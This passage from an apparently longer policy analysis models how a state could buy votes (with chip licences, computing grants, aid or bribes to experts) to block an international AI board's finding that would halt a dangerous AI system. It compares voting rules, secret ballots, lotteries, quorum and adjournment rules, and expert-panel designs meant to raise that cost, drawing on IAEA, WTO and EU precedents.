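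Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the group, told reporters on 1 December that the world was divided between those who saw technology as a source of progress and those who saw it as a threat. He placed the United States with the "builders", according to the Korean SBS report *헬버그 미 국무차관 "'팍스 실리카'는 미래 결정할 자유 위한 것"*. A government that wanted American chips could take this as a hint about how Washington would view a vote for a halt, although Helberg was not discussing such a vote.

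On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed another declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure was "a shared endeavor" and planned five working groups. The text contains no promise about voting in international bodies. The next day, the Commerce Department included Singapore, one of the signatories, among the five countries that needed new chip licences.

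Singapore's experience is a warning to governments that might accept chips in return for their votes. The two decisions were consistent, since both aimed to keep technology away from hostile states, but membership did not guarantee easier access. If State A offers State B a five-year licence worth $10 million a year, State A might value the offer at $50 million. But if State B expects State A to cancel the licence after two years, the offer is worth only $20 million to State B.

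Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed the November declaration. Bahrain signed the June statement before the group had formally admitted it, so a government can show its support while waiting for the benefits of membership. Saudi Arabia has made commercial deals with the United States worth $20 billion, according to a November 2025 announcement listed in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. That total covers commercial deals in general, so chips may account for only part of it.

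China would find it harder to offer chips for votes because its own companies are short of them. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented from abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. China can more easily offer construction finance or help with its AI models. Some Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which makes them useful to poorer countries but a weak inducement, because a government can download them however it votes.

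### Buying 12 or 18 votes

Suppose the 35-member AI board uses a fixed-count rule, so State A needs 18 votes to block a threshold finding under a simple majority and 12 under the two-thirds rule. Before anyone makes an offer, the members are divided as follows:

| Members | Number | Position | What State A might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A and three close partners | 4 | No | Nothing |
| Governments that fear the system or want State A to halt | 13 | Yes | They would cost too much |
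| Countries with data centers that depend on imported chips | 6 | Open | Export licences |
| Poorer countries with little computing | 8 | Open | Free remote computing |
| Middle-income countries seeking investment | 4 | Open | A subsidised data center |

News from 2026 suggests which countries might be in the open groups. Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil needed American licences, while Chile, Costa Rica and Panama were joining a group that offered closer cooperation on AI. This doesn't mean any of them would sell a vote. Chile, for example, refused to support the United States over Iraq while waiting for a trade agreement.

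The six chip importers' votes are the cheapest for State A to buy, at an assumed $5 million per licence for extra checks against diversion. State A gives each poorer country the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, which would cost about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The American rule of November 2026 sets about the same limit on the computing power that can be provided to Chinese companies without a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

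Under a simple majority, State A needs 14 more votes. Six licences and eight computing grants would cost it about $135 million. Under the two-thirds rule it needs only eight more votes, so six licences and two grants would be enough, at a cost of about $56 million. It would not have to pay for a data center in either case.

These totals assume that every open government accepts what State A offers. If State A had to buy every vote in the blocking coalition at a single price, the totals would be higher:

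| Payment for each vote | 12 votes | 18 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing from 750 chips for a year, about $13 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| Extra US aid to a Council member in a typical year, $16 million | $192 million | $288 million |
| Extra US aid in an especially prominent year, $45 million | $540 million | $810 million |
| A 10 percent subsidy for a $1 billion data center, $100 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
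| The whole $1 billion data center | $12 billion | $18 billion |

The aid figures are Kuziemko and Werker's seat premiums in mid-1990s prices. Adjusting for American inflation since then would roughly double them. A government that knew its vote would decide the future of State A's AI industry would probably ask for much more.

Even so, the AI industry handles sums of this size in ordinary business. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and one company, Megaspeed, which would pay for 12 whole data centers in this example. Official programs are smaller. The United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance to Pax Silica in June, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million. A government that spent that much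 on votes could buy 18 at nearly $14 million each.

State A would rarely have to pay for a whole data center, because the company that builds one expects to earn its money back from customers. If the company already planned to build abroad, State A would only have to compensate it for choosing State B over its preferred site. State B could receive a $1 billion project that cost State A $50 million or less.

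### One leading state against the finding, or two

State A would face a much harder contest if State C, another leading AI power, wanted to uphold the finding. Suppose State C can spend $1 billion and the members are otherwise indifferent. If State A bid first, it would have to offer benefits worth about $1.94 billion under a simple majority or $1.46 billion under the two-thirds rule.

Paying in licences could make those offers much cheaper. If each licence is worth ten times as much to the recipient as it costs State A, the totals fall to $194 million and $146 million. State C cannot make the same saving with cash, because each dollar of benefit costs it a dollar, but it can match State A's advantage if it makes its own advanced chips.

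A rival supplier would also weaken State A's threats. If State A were the only supplier, State B might lose chips it values at $50 million by voting yes. If State C could supply chips nearly as good for $5 million more, most of State B's loss would be the extra $5 million.

Now suppose State C also wants to block the finding and brings three partners with it. Eight votes are then against the finding, nine are for it and 18 are open. To block it, the two leading states need ten more votes under a simple majority, at a cost of about $83 million, or four under the two-thirds rule, at a cost of $20 million. Supporters would need nine of the open votes under a simple majority or 15 under the two-thirds rule, and neither of the two main chip suppliers would be on their side.

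Each leading state might try to let the other pay, but the sums are too small for that to be a serious obstacle. Governments that depended on imported chips would also find it harder to refuse, because they could no longer turn to State C if State A cut them off.

Whether State C would join State A depends partly on what a finding would halt. If the halt applied only to State A's system, State C could gain by catching up. If it applied to every system with the same capability, and State C was only a few months behind, it would soon stop State C's work too. In November 2026 the United States was tightening China's access to chips, so the two leading AI powers were rivals, but rivals can still share an interest in avoiding a halt that would apply to both.

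### Reasons the votes might cost more

A chip shortage would limit some offers much more than others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed certain chip sales to China only if the exporter certified that the United States had enough supply and that the sales would not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. A government that puts domestic supply first might hesitate to promise large numbers of chips abroad.

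But 18 grants of remote computing, each equal to 750 chips, would take only 13,500 chips. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and equipment, a $1 billion data center holds about 20,000 chips, and 18 of them would need 360,000. The shortage is therefore a much better argument against paying with data centers than against paying with computing time.

Domestic opposition would also make generous offers harder. After the smuggling reports, American officials were under pressure to restrict chip sales, and critics would attack a licence for a country suspected of passing chips to China. The same pressure makes it easier to refuse licences, so State A's politicians might object to paying for votes with chips but support threats to withhold chips that had the same effect.

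State A might also damage its companies' reputation if it cut off State B's chips over a vote. Other customers would see that their supply depended on politics and might look for another supplier or pay more for chips from State C. This could easily cost a large exporter more than a few hundred million dollars. The potential loss would deter State A less if customers had no good alternative, or if State A expected a halt to harm its companies even more.

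Members' own fear of the AI system could raise the price of their votes more than anything else. Suppose State B thinks that the system, if allowed to run, has a one percent chance of causing it $20 billion in damage, an expected loss of $200 million. If State B knew that its vote would decide the result, it would want at least $200 million to vote to let the system run. If it thought its vote had only a one in ten chance of deciding the result, $20 million would be enough.

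Fear therefore protects a finding best when the vote is close. But even if a government's vote changed nothing, voters at home might punish it for voting to keep a dangerous system running. State A's own leaders might also be afraid, and if they believed the test results, they might accept the finding and stop the system themselves.

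## Voting rules that raise the price of blocking an AI halt finding

An AI treaty could not stop State A from offering money or export licences for votes, but its voting rules could determine how many votes State A needs and whether it can check that it got the votes it paid for. The examples below use invented prices: a government that believes the evidence wants $20 million to vote against the finding and $5 million to abstain, because an abstention is easier to explain at home.

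### Counting abstentions and absences

The IAEA Board's vote on Iran in September 2026 shows how much depends on the treatment of abstentions. Twenty-three governments voted yes, three voted no and eight abstained, and one could not vote because of its debts to the agency. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, named Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand among those that abstained. The same positions would have led to different results under other rules:

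| Rule | Result | Yes votes that would have to become no votes to block | Yes votes that would have to become abstentions to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | Adopted | 10 | 20 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Adopted | 6 | 18 |
| 18 yes votes out of 35 | Adopted | 6 | 6 |
| 24 yes votes out of 35 | Failed | 0 | 0 |

At the invented prices, blocking would cost $100 million under the actual present-and-voting rule, because 20 abstentions are cheaper than ten no votes. Under a fixed count of 18, it would cost $30 million. The present-and-voting rule makes it more expensive to block a finding by paying governments that would rather stay out of a quarrel, since each abstention helps the blocker only half as much as a no vote.

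Governments know the rule when they decide how to vote, so the recount does not predict the result under a different rule. With a fixed threshold of 24 yes votes, the resolution would have been one vote short, and one of the eight abstainers might have voted yes because abstaining would no longer have looked neutral.

A present-and-voting rule also makes wrongful halts easier to obtain. The Human Rights Council appointed an investigator on Russia with only 17 yes votes out of 47, because 24 members abstained. A state that wanted to halt a rival's safe system could pay governments with doubts to abstain, then win with a few votes. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of yes votes. But a minimum of 12 would have let State A block a finding with September's level of support by buying 12 abstentions, instead of the 20 needed without a minimum.

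A buyer can block a finding more cheaply by preventing a quorum than by winning the vote. If the three opponents and eight abstainers had all stayed away in September, exactly 24 governors would have remained, the minimum the IAEA requires, so one more absence would have prevented the vote. Japan and its allies prevented a vote this way at the whaling commission in 2011 by walking out. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by requiring no quorum for threshold findings.

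### Making opponents vote to reject a finding

Under a reversed rule, a technical panel's finding takes effect unless a set majority of governments votes to reject it. If all 35 governments vote yes or no, requiring 18 to reject gives the same result as requiring 18 to approve. But abstentions and absences leave the finding in place under the reversed rule.

Given governments' positions in September 2026, opponents would have needed 15 more votes to reach 18, or 21 more to reach 24. Each of those additional governments would have had to vote openly against the finding. Fifteen such votes would cost $300 million, ten times the price of the six abstentions that would be enough to block it under a fixed requirement of 18 yes votes.

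Requiring a larger majority to reject a finding further raises the price of blocking it. If 24 members must vote to reject a finding, blockers who bid first need 2.92 times their rival's budget, compared with 1.46 times if 24 must vote to approve it. If the rival has $100 million, the blockers need $292 million instead of $146 million.

The model with one buyer and uncertain members gives lower prices but a similar ratio. If each government's loss from a failed finding could be anything up to $20 million, the formula in Louis-Sidois and Musolff puts the cost of blocking at about $69 million when State A needs 24 votes and $34 million when it needs 12.

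Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that unanimity protects against vote buying in a way no other rule does. If all 35 members had to reject the finding, each would know its vote was decisive, and State A would have to pay each the maximum of $20 million, or $700 million in total. Unanimity is also the only rule that defeats Dal Bó's nearly free offer.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this extreme version to settle trade disputes. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a government that lost a case could block the ruling by withholding its consent. Since 1995, members have adopted a panel's ruling automatically unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. Rejection therefore requires the consent of the government that won, and members have never rejected a ruling this way.

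The reversed rule applied to rulings, but appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, still required every member's consent. The United States withheld its consent, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not hear the appeal.

The European Union adopted a milder version in 2011 for governments that break its limits on deficits and debt. Under the earlier rule, the EU's finance ministers had to approve each step by a qualified majority, a weighted supermajority, and in 2003 they did not reach one against France and Germany. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* (2014) attributes the change to lawmakers' awareness that the old procedure had design faults and had worked badly. A fine proposed by the European Commission, the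 EU's executive, now stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The text of one of the new laws, reproduced by Lexploria, says the ministers' role in sanctions "should be limited".

There is little evidence that this worked. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the Commission reviewed the new rules and considered them too recent to judge. In 2016, the Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines that Spain and Portugal faced over their deficits. The reversed rule made it hard for governments to block a fine, but it still depended on the Commission wanting to impose one.

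Seikel (2016) argues that reversed voting shifted power from governments to the Commission and gave it more discretion. On an AI board, the same shift could let a captured panel impose a halt that most governments thought unjustified. If 24 votes were needed to reject the finding, the halt would stand even if 23 governments voted against it.

A rough calculation shows the cost in wrongful halts even without bribery. Suppose the panel issues a finding for 90 percent of dangerous systems and, by mistake, for ten percent of safe ones. Each of the 35 governments then reads the evidence correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the panel and of the others, and votes accordingly:

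| Rule after the panel issues a finding | Dangerous systems halted | Safe systems halted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 must approve | 18% | Almost none |
| 18 must approve, or 18 must reject | 80% | 1% |
| 24 must reject | 90% | 8% |

Requiring 24 rejections instead of 18 to block a halt catches ten more dangerous systems in every hundred but wrongly halts seven more safe ones. This tradeoff is much better when governments are better informed. If each were right 80 percent of the time, the board would wrongly halt only about 0.3 percent of safe systems, even with 24 rejections required. Real governments would make many of the same errors as the panel, so wrongful halts would probably be more common than this.

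Requiring unanimity to reject a finding carries a further risk, because a single government could keep a false finding in force. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, observes that EU governments use their individual vetoes to demand money or concessions on unrelated matters. A government on the AI board could likewise refuse to vote against a mistaken finding until State A paid it.

### Secret ballots

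A secret ballot prevents State A from checking whether a government kept its promise. In their 2019 draft, Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that when a committee publishes only its decision, a buyer can pay only for the result. The buyer must then offer each member of a bare majority enough to cover the largest possible loss. With losses of up to $20 million and 18 votes needed, secrecy raises the price from about $48 million to $360 million.

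But secrecy also removes the penalty that voters at home might impose on a government that ignored the evidence. Take the earlier example, in which a failed finding costs each government $20 million and a public no vote costs it another $5 million in trust at home. When State A needs 18 votes, blocking would cost:

| Ballot | How State A pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A set amount for each vote | $450 million |
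| Public | A small sum, with a large promise for decisive votes | $175 million |
| Secret | Only if the finding fails | $360 million |

Secrecy therefore makes blocking more expensive for a buyer that can reward decisive votes and cheaper for one that can't. None of the known cases of pressure involved an offer tied to a decisive vote, and public opinion seems to have mattered a great deal to Chile in 2003. This is some reason to think keeping governments accountable to their citizens is worth more than secrecy. The case for secrecy is stronger if most members face little public scrutiny.

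The board would also have to decide whether to publish the vote totals. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe an example in which a buyer can exploit the number of yes votes even without knowing who cast them. Publishing only the result would prevent this but make miscounting harder to detect.

State A could respond by paying members to stay away, since it can see who is absent. With a quorum of 24, twelve absences at $5 million each would stop the vote for $60 million, so a secret ballot would achieve very little without protection for the quorum. State A could also threaten to punish every member if the finding passed. It would not need to know how anyone voted, but it would have to punish its supporters too.

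The precedents for secret ballots come mainly from elections, and the IAEA uses them only for that purpose. The FAO instructs delegates to hand over their phones before voting, which suggests that even a secret ballot needs protection from delegates who want to prove how they voted.

### Larger and more varied boards

Adding seats seems an obvious way to make a board expensive to buy, but the models disagree about how much it helps. Suppose the AI board grew from 35 members to 43 and still decided by simple majority, so that State A needed 22 votes instead of 18:

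- At a set price of $20 million per vote, blocking would cost $440 million instead of $360 million, an increase of 22 percent.
- With one buyer and uncertain losses of up to $20 million, it would cost about $53 million instead of $48 million. The increase is smaller because each member of a larger board is less likely to cast the deciding vote.
- With two buyers who each bid once, the cost multiple would hardly change, from 1.94 to 1.95.

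A larger board might also be slightly more accurate, since individual errors would matter less. But drafters would have to choose the size at the start, because it can be hard to change later. An amendment to enlarge the IAEA Board from 35 seats to 43 took from 1977 to 1999 to negotiate, and Mayhew notes that it had still not entered into force in 2026. Even in 1956, when 12 governments met to negotiate the agency's founding treaty, proposals for the Board ranged from 16 members to 24.

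The advice on diversity is less settled. In their draft, Louis-Sidois and Musolff recommend choosing members with different backgrounds and requiring a large majority for the outcome the buyer wants. Diversity makes it more likely that some members would lose a lot by selling their votes, which raises the price when the buyer needs nearly every member.

This advice assumes that members with the same losses follow the same strategy. An example in the published version supports the opposite advice. If 35 governments all know that each would lose $10 million, they can settle on 17 taking the money and the rest refusing, so the finding survives. To rule that out, State A has to pay 18 governments the full $10 million each, or $180 million in total. When losses vary between zero and $20 million and nobody knows anyone else's, the price is only $48 million, although the average loss is the same.

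The varied board is cheap to buy off because its members are uncertain of one another's positions. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by declaring their positions before the vote, but State A would then also know which members to approach.

It is safer to aim for members whose governments depend on different things. If 18 members all needed chips from State A, one licensing office could make deals with the whole blocking coalition. If six needed chips, six sold food to State A and six wanted loans, State A would have to involve several ministries, and more people would know about the deals.

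### Drawing members by lot and voting at the same moment

A treaty could draw the voting members by lot a day or two before each vote, instead of giving governments two-year seats. Ancient Athens chose jurors on the morning of the trial, partly to prevent bribery. The WTO's Appellate Body assigned three of its seven members to each case by a rotation designed to be unpredictable. The IAEA draws lots only to choose which country votes first in a roll call.

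Suppose an AI treaty has 175 members and fills its 35 board seats by lot. State A would need deals with about 109 countries to be about 95 percent sure of having 18 votes. Paying them all in advance, at $20 million each, would cost $2.18 billion, about six times the price of 18 votes on a fixed board.

State A would spend less if it promised payment only to governments that were drawn and voted no. About 22 of the 109 would be drawn, so it would pay roughly $436 million, only a fifth more than on a fixed board. It would still have to negotiate secretly with all 109 governments before the draw, because two days afterward is too little time to arrange a data center or trade agreement. The lottery would not protect against a public threat, which reaches all 175 governments as easily as 35.

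A randomly chosen board might also know less about AI. If each government's chance of reading the evidence correctly fell from 60 percent to 55, the chance of a correct majority would fall from 89 percent to about 72. To limit this drop, the treaty could provide for training all member governments to read the tests, not only those with seats.

Simultaneous voting has a smaller effect, and whether it raises or lowers the buyer's cost depends on the size of the board. In a roll call, early voters may expect later ones to give State A the result it wants regardless of how the early voters vote, so they have little reason to refuse its money. Louis-Sidois and Musolff concluded in their 2019 draft that voting in turn lowers the buyer's cost, but in the published version they compared the two methods more fully and found that this is true only of large committees.

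For a board of 35 with uncertain losses of up to $20 million, their formulas give a blocking cost of about $39 million in a roll call and $48 million in a simultaneous vote. For a council of 15, like the one MIRI proposed, blocking costs about $38 million in a roll call and $32 million in a simultaneous vote, so a roll call would be better. Blocking costs about the same under either method on a board of about 22. A simultaneous electronic vote would still have a practical advantage on a small council, because nobody could lobby members partway through the vote.

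### Expert panels with fixed terms

If a panel's finding takes effect by default, the cost of buying its members matters as much as the cost of buying governments. The law treats a personal payment for a decision as bribery, which gives experts one protection that governments lack.

An expert may also be much cheaper to bribe. A bribe of $10 million would be trivial to many governments but could transform an individual's life. State A would need to bribe five experts on a panel of nine, which would cost $50 million. It could also offer an expert a well-paid job after their term, which would be harder to recognise as a bribe.

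Fixed, non-renewable terms remove another source of pressure. Members of the WTO's Appellate Body served four-year terms, renewable once if every government agreed. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had helped to write. His colleagues then knew that they could lose their posts over a ruling. The IAEA's rules place the Director General "under the authority" and control of the Board, so a captured board could pressure the staff as well.

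Staggered terms would slow a state's attempt to fill the panel with allies. If the nine experts each served nine years and one left every year, State A would need at least five years to appoint a majority. A treaty could also require that the experts for each test be drawn by lot from a larger list, so that nobody knew in advance whom to approach. A state could still block every appointment, as happened at the WTO, unless the treaty provided for vacancies to be filled automatically when governments could not agree.

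The main drawback is that experts who cannot lose their posts may keep making wrong findings for a long time. A cautious panel might halt one safe system after another, and governments could only reject its findings case by case. Allowing a two-thirds vote to remove an expert for misconduct, but not for disagreement over a finding, would leave some control without bringing back the pressure on experts.

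### Motions to adjourn

State A would not need to defeat a finding if it could postpone it, as opponents of the shipping framework did in 2025. The IAEA's rules let any governor move to adjourn the debate. After the mover, two governors may speak on each side, and the Board then votes immediately. A motion to adjourn the whole meeting is voted on without debate. Both motions take precedence over the proposal and need only a simple majority of the votes cast.

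Suppose State A can buy a vote for delay for $5 million, the same price as an abstention, because such a vote is easy to defend. Eighteen of these votes would cost $90 million, a quarter of the $360 million needed to buy 18 votes against the evidence. Raising the majority needed to defeat a finding would accomplish nothing if State A could buy an adjournment instead.

The simplest protection is a deadline. Under a reversed rule, the finding would take effect on a fixed date unless enough governments had rejected it by then, so an adjournment would help the finding's supporters. Where governments must approve a finding, the treaty would have to ban adjournment or require the same majority to adjourn as to defeat the finding.

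State A could then turn to other procedures. Under the IAEA's rules, governors vote on amendments, and on whether the Board has the authority to act, before they vote on the proposal. An amendment could require one more test or raise the threshold. The treaty should therefore make the board vote on the panel's finding as it stands.

If the AI board copied the IAEA's limit on reopening a question, buying votes successfully once could let State A keep running the system for four months. An exception for new test results would shorten that period.

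A strict deadline would cause more wrongful halts if tests were faulty and nobody had time to check them. The treaty could allow a single delay of a week or two that only the panel could request.

### Disclosure of payments

Requiring governments to publish benefits they receive from other members can make votes cheaper to buy if they must publish before the vote. Under the model in the 2019 draft, secret offers would cost State A $360 million for 18 votes, because each government would suspect that its own vote was decisive. If a public register showed that State A had made offers to all 35 governments, the price would fall to about $48 million.

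Disclosure can still work if it embarrasses the recipients. Suppose appearing on the register costs a government trust at home that it values at $5 million. State A's cheapest plan would then be to pay about 23 governments roughly $186 million in total. That is far more than $48 million, but still only about half the price of secret offers. In this model, a register published in advance makes blocking more expensive than secrecy does only if the embarrassment costs each government at least about $13 million.

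Publishing the payments a year after the vote would avoid most of this problem, because nobody could use the register to judge whether the result was already settled. It would also give auditors and journalists a record to compare with the votes. The whaling commission's 2011 rule on fees creates a similar record.

State A could switch to benefits that do not look like payments, such as a faster export licence or a company's decision to build in one country rather than another. A register of only aid and loans would miss both. Adding licences to it would reveal commercial secrets, so the treaty might have to let auditors see the details in confidence.

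### Three designs compared

A buyer looks for the weakest point in the whole procedure, so the rules have to be judged together. Consider three complete designs for the 35-member board:

- **IAEA copy.** A majority of the votes cast makes a finding, members vote in public, and 24 must be present.
- **Two-thirds approval.** The rules are the same, except that a finding needs 24 yes votes.
- **Panel default.** Nine experts on single, staggered terms issue findings, which take effect after two weeks unless 18 governments vote to reject them. If the panel declines to issue a finding, 18 yes votes can make one anyway. There is no quorum, and nobody can adjourn.

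Assume a single buyer faces 35 governments that all read the evidence correctly. Each government wants $20 million to vote against the evidence and $5 million to abstain or stay away, and each expert would take $10 million. Under the IAEA copy and the two-thirds rule, the board can vote regardless of what its technical staff conclude.

| Design | Cheapest way to block a true finding | Cost | Cheapest way to obtain a false finding | Cost |
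|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA copy | 12 absences | $60 million | 1 yes vote and 34 abstentions | $190 million |
| Two-thirds approval | 12 absences or abstentions | $60 million | 24 yes votes | $480 million |
| Panel default | 5 experts and 18 abstentions | $140 million | 5 experts and 18 abstentions | $140 million |

Two-thirds approval protects very well against a false finding but hardly at all against a blocked one. It would suit drafters who feared a malicious halt more than a dangerous system. The panel default more than doubles the cost of blocking a finding, but it also makes a false finding cheaper to buy than either of the other designs does.

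The panel default works only if governments can make a finding without the panel's agreement. Otherwise State A could block a finding for $50 million by buying five experts, and the governments would never get to vote. Requiring 24 rejections instead of 18 would not help. State A would still go through the panel, so blocking would still cost $140 million, but the price of a false finding would fall to $110 million because a buyer would need only 12 abstentions to protect it.

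Better protection for the experts would raise the price of blocking much more. If fixed terms, selection by lot and the risk of prosecution raised the price of bribing each expert from $10 million to $50 million, blocking a true finding and obtaining a false one would each cost $340 million. These figures hold only if governments can recognise a dishonest report. If most governments had to rely on the panel to tell them what a system could do, either buyer might need to bribe only five experts.
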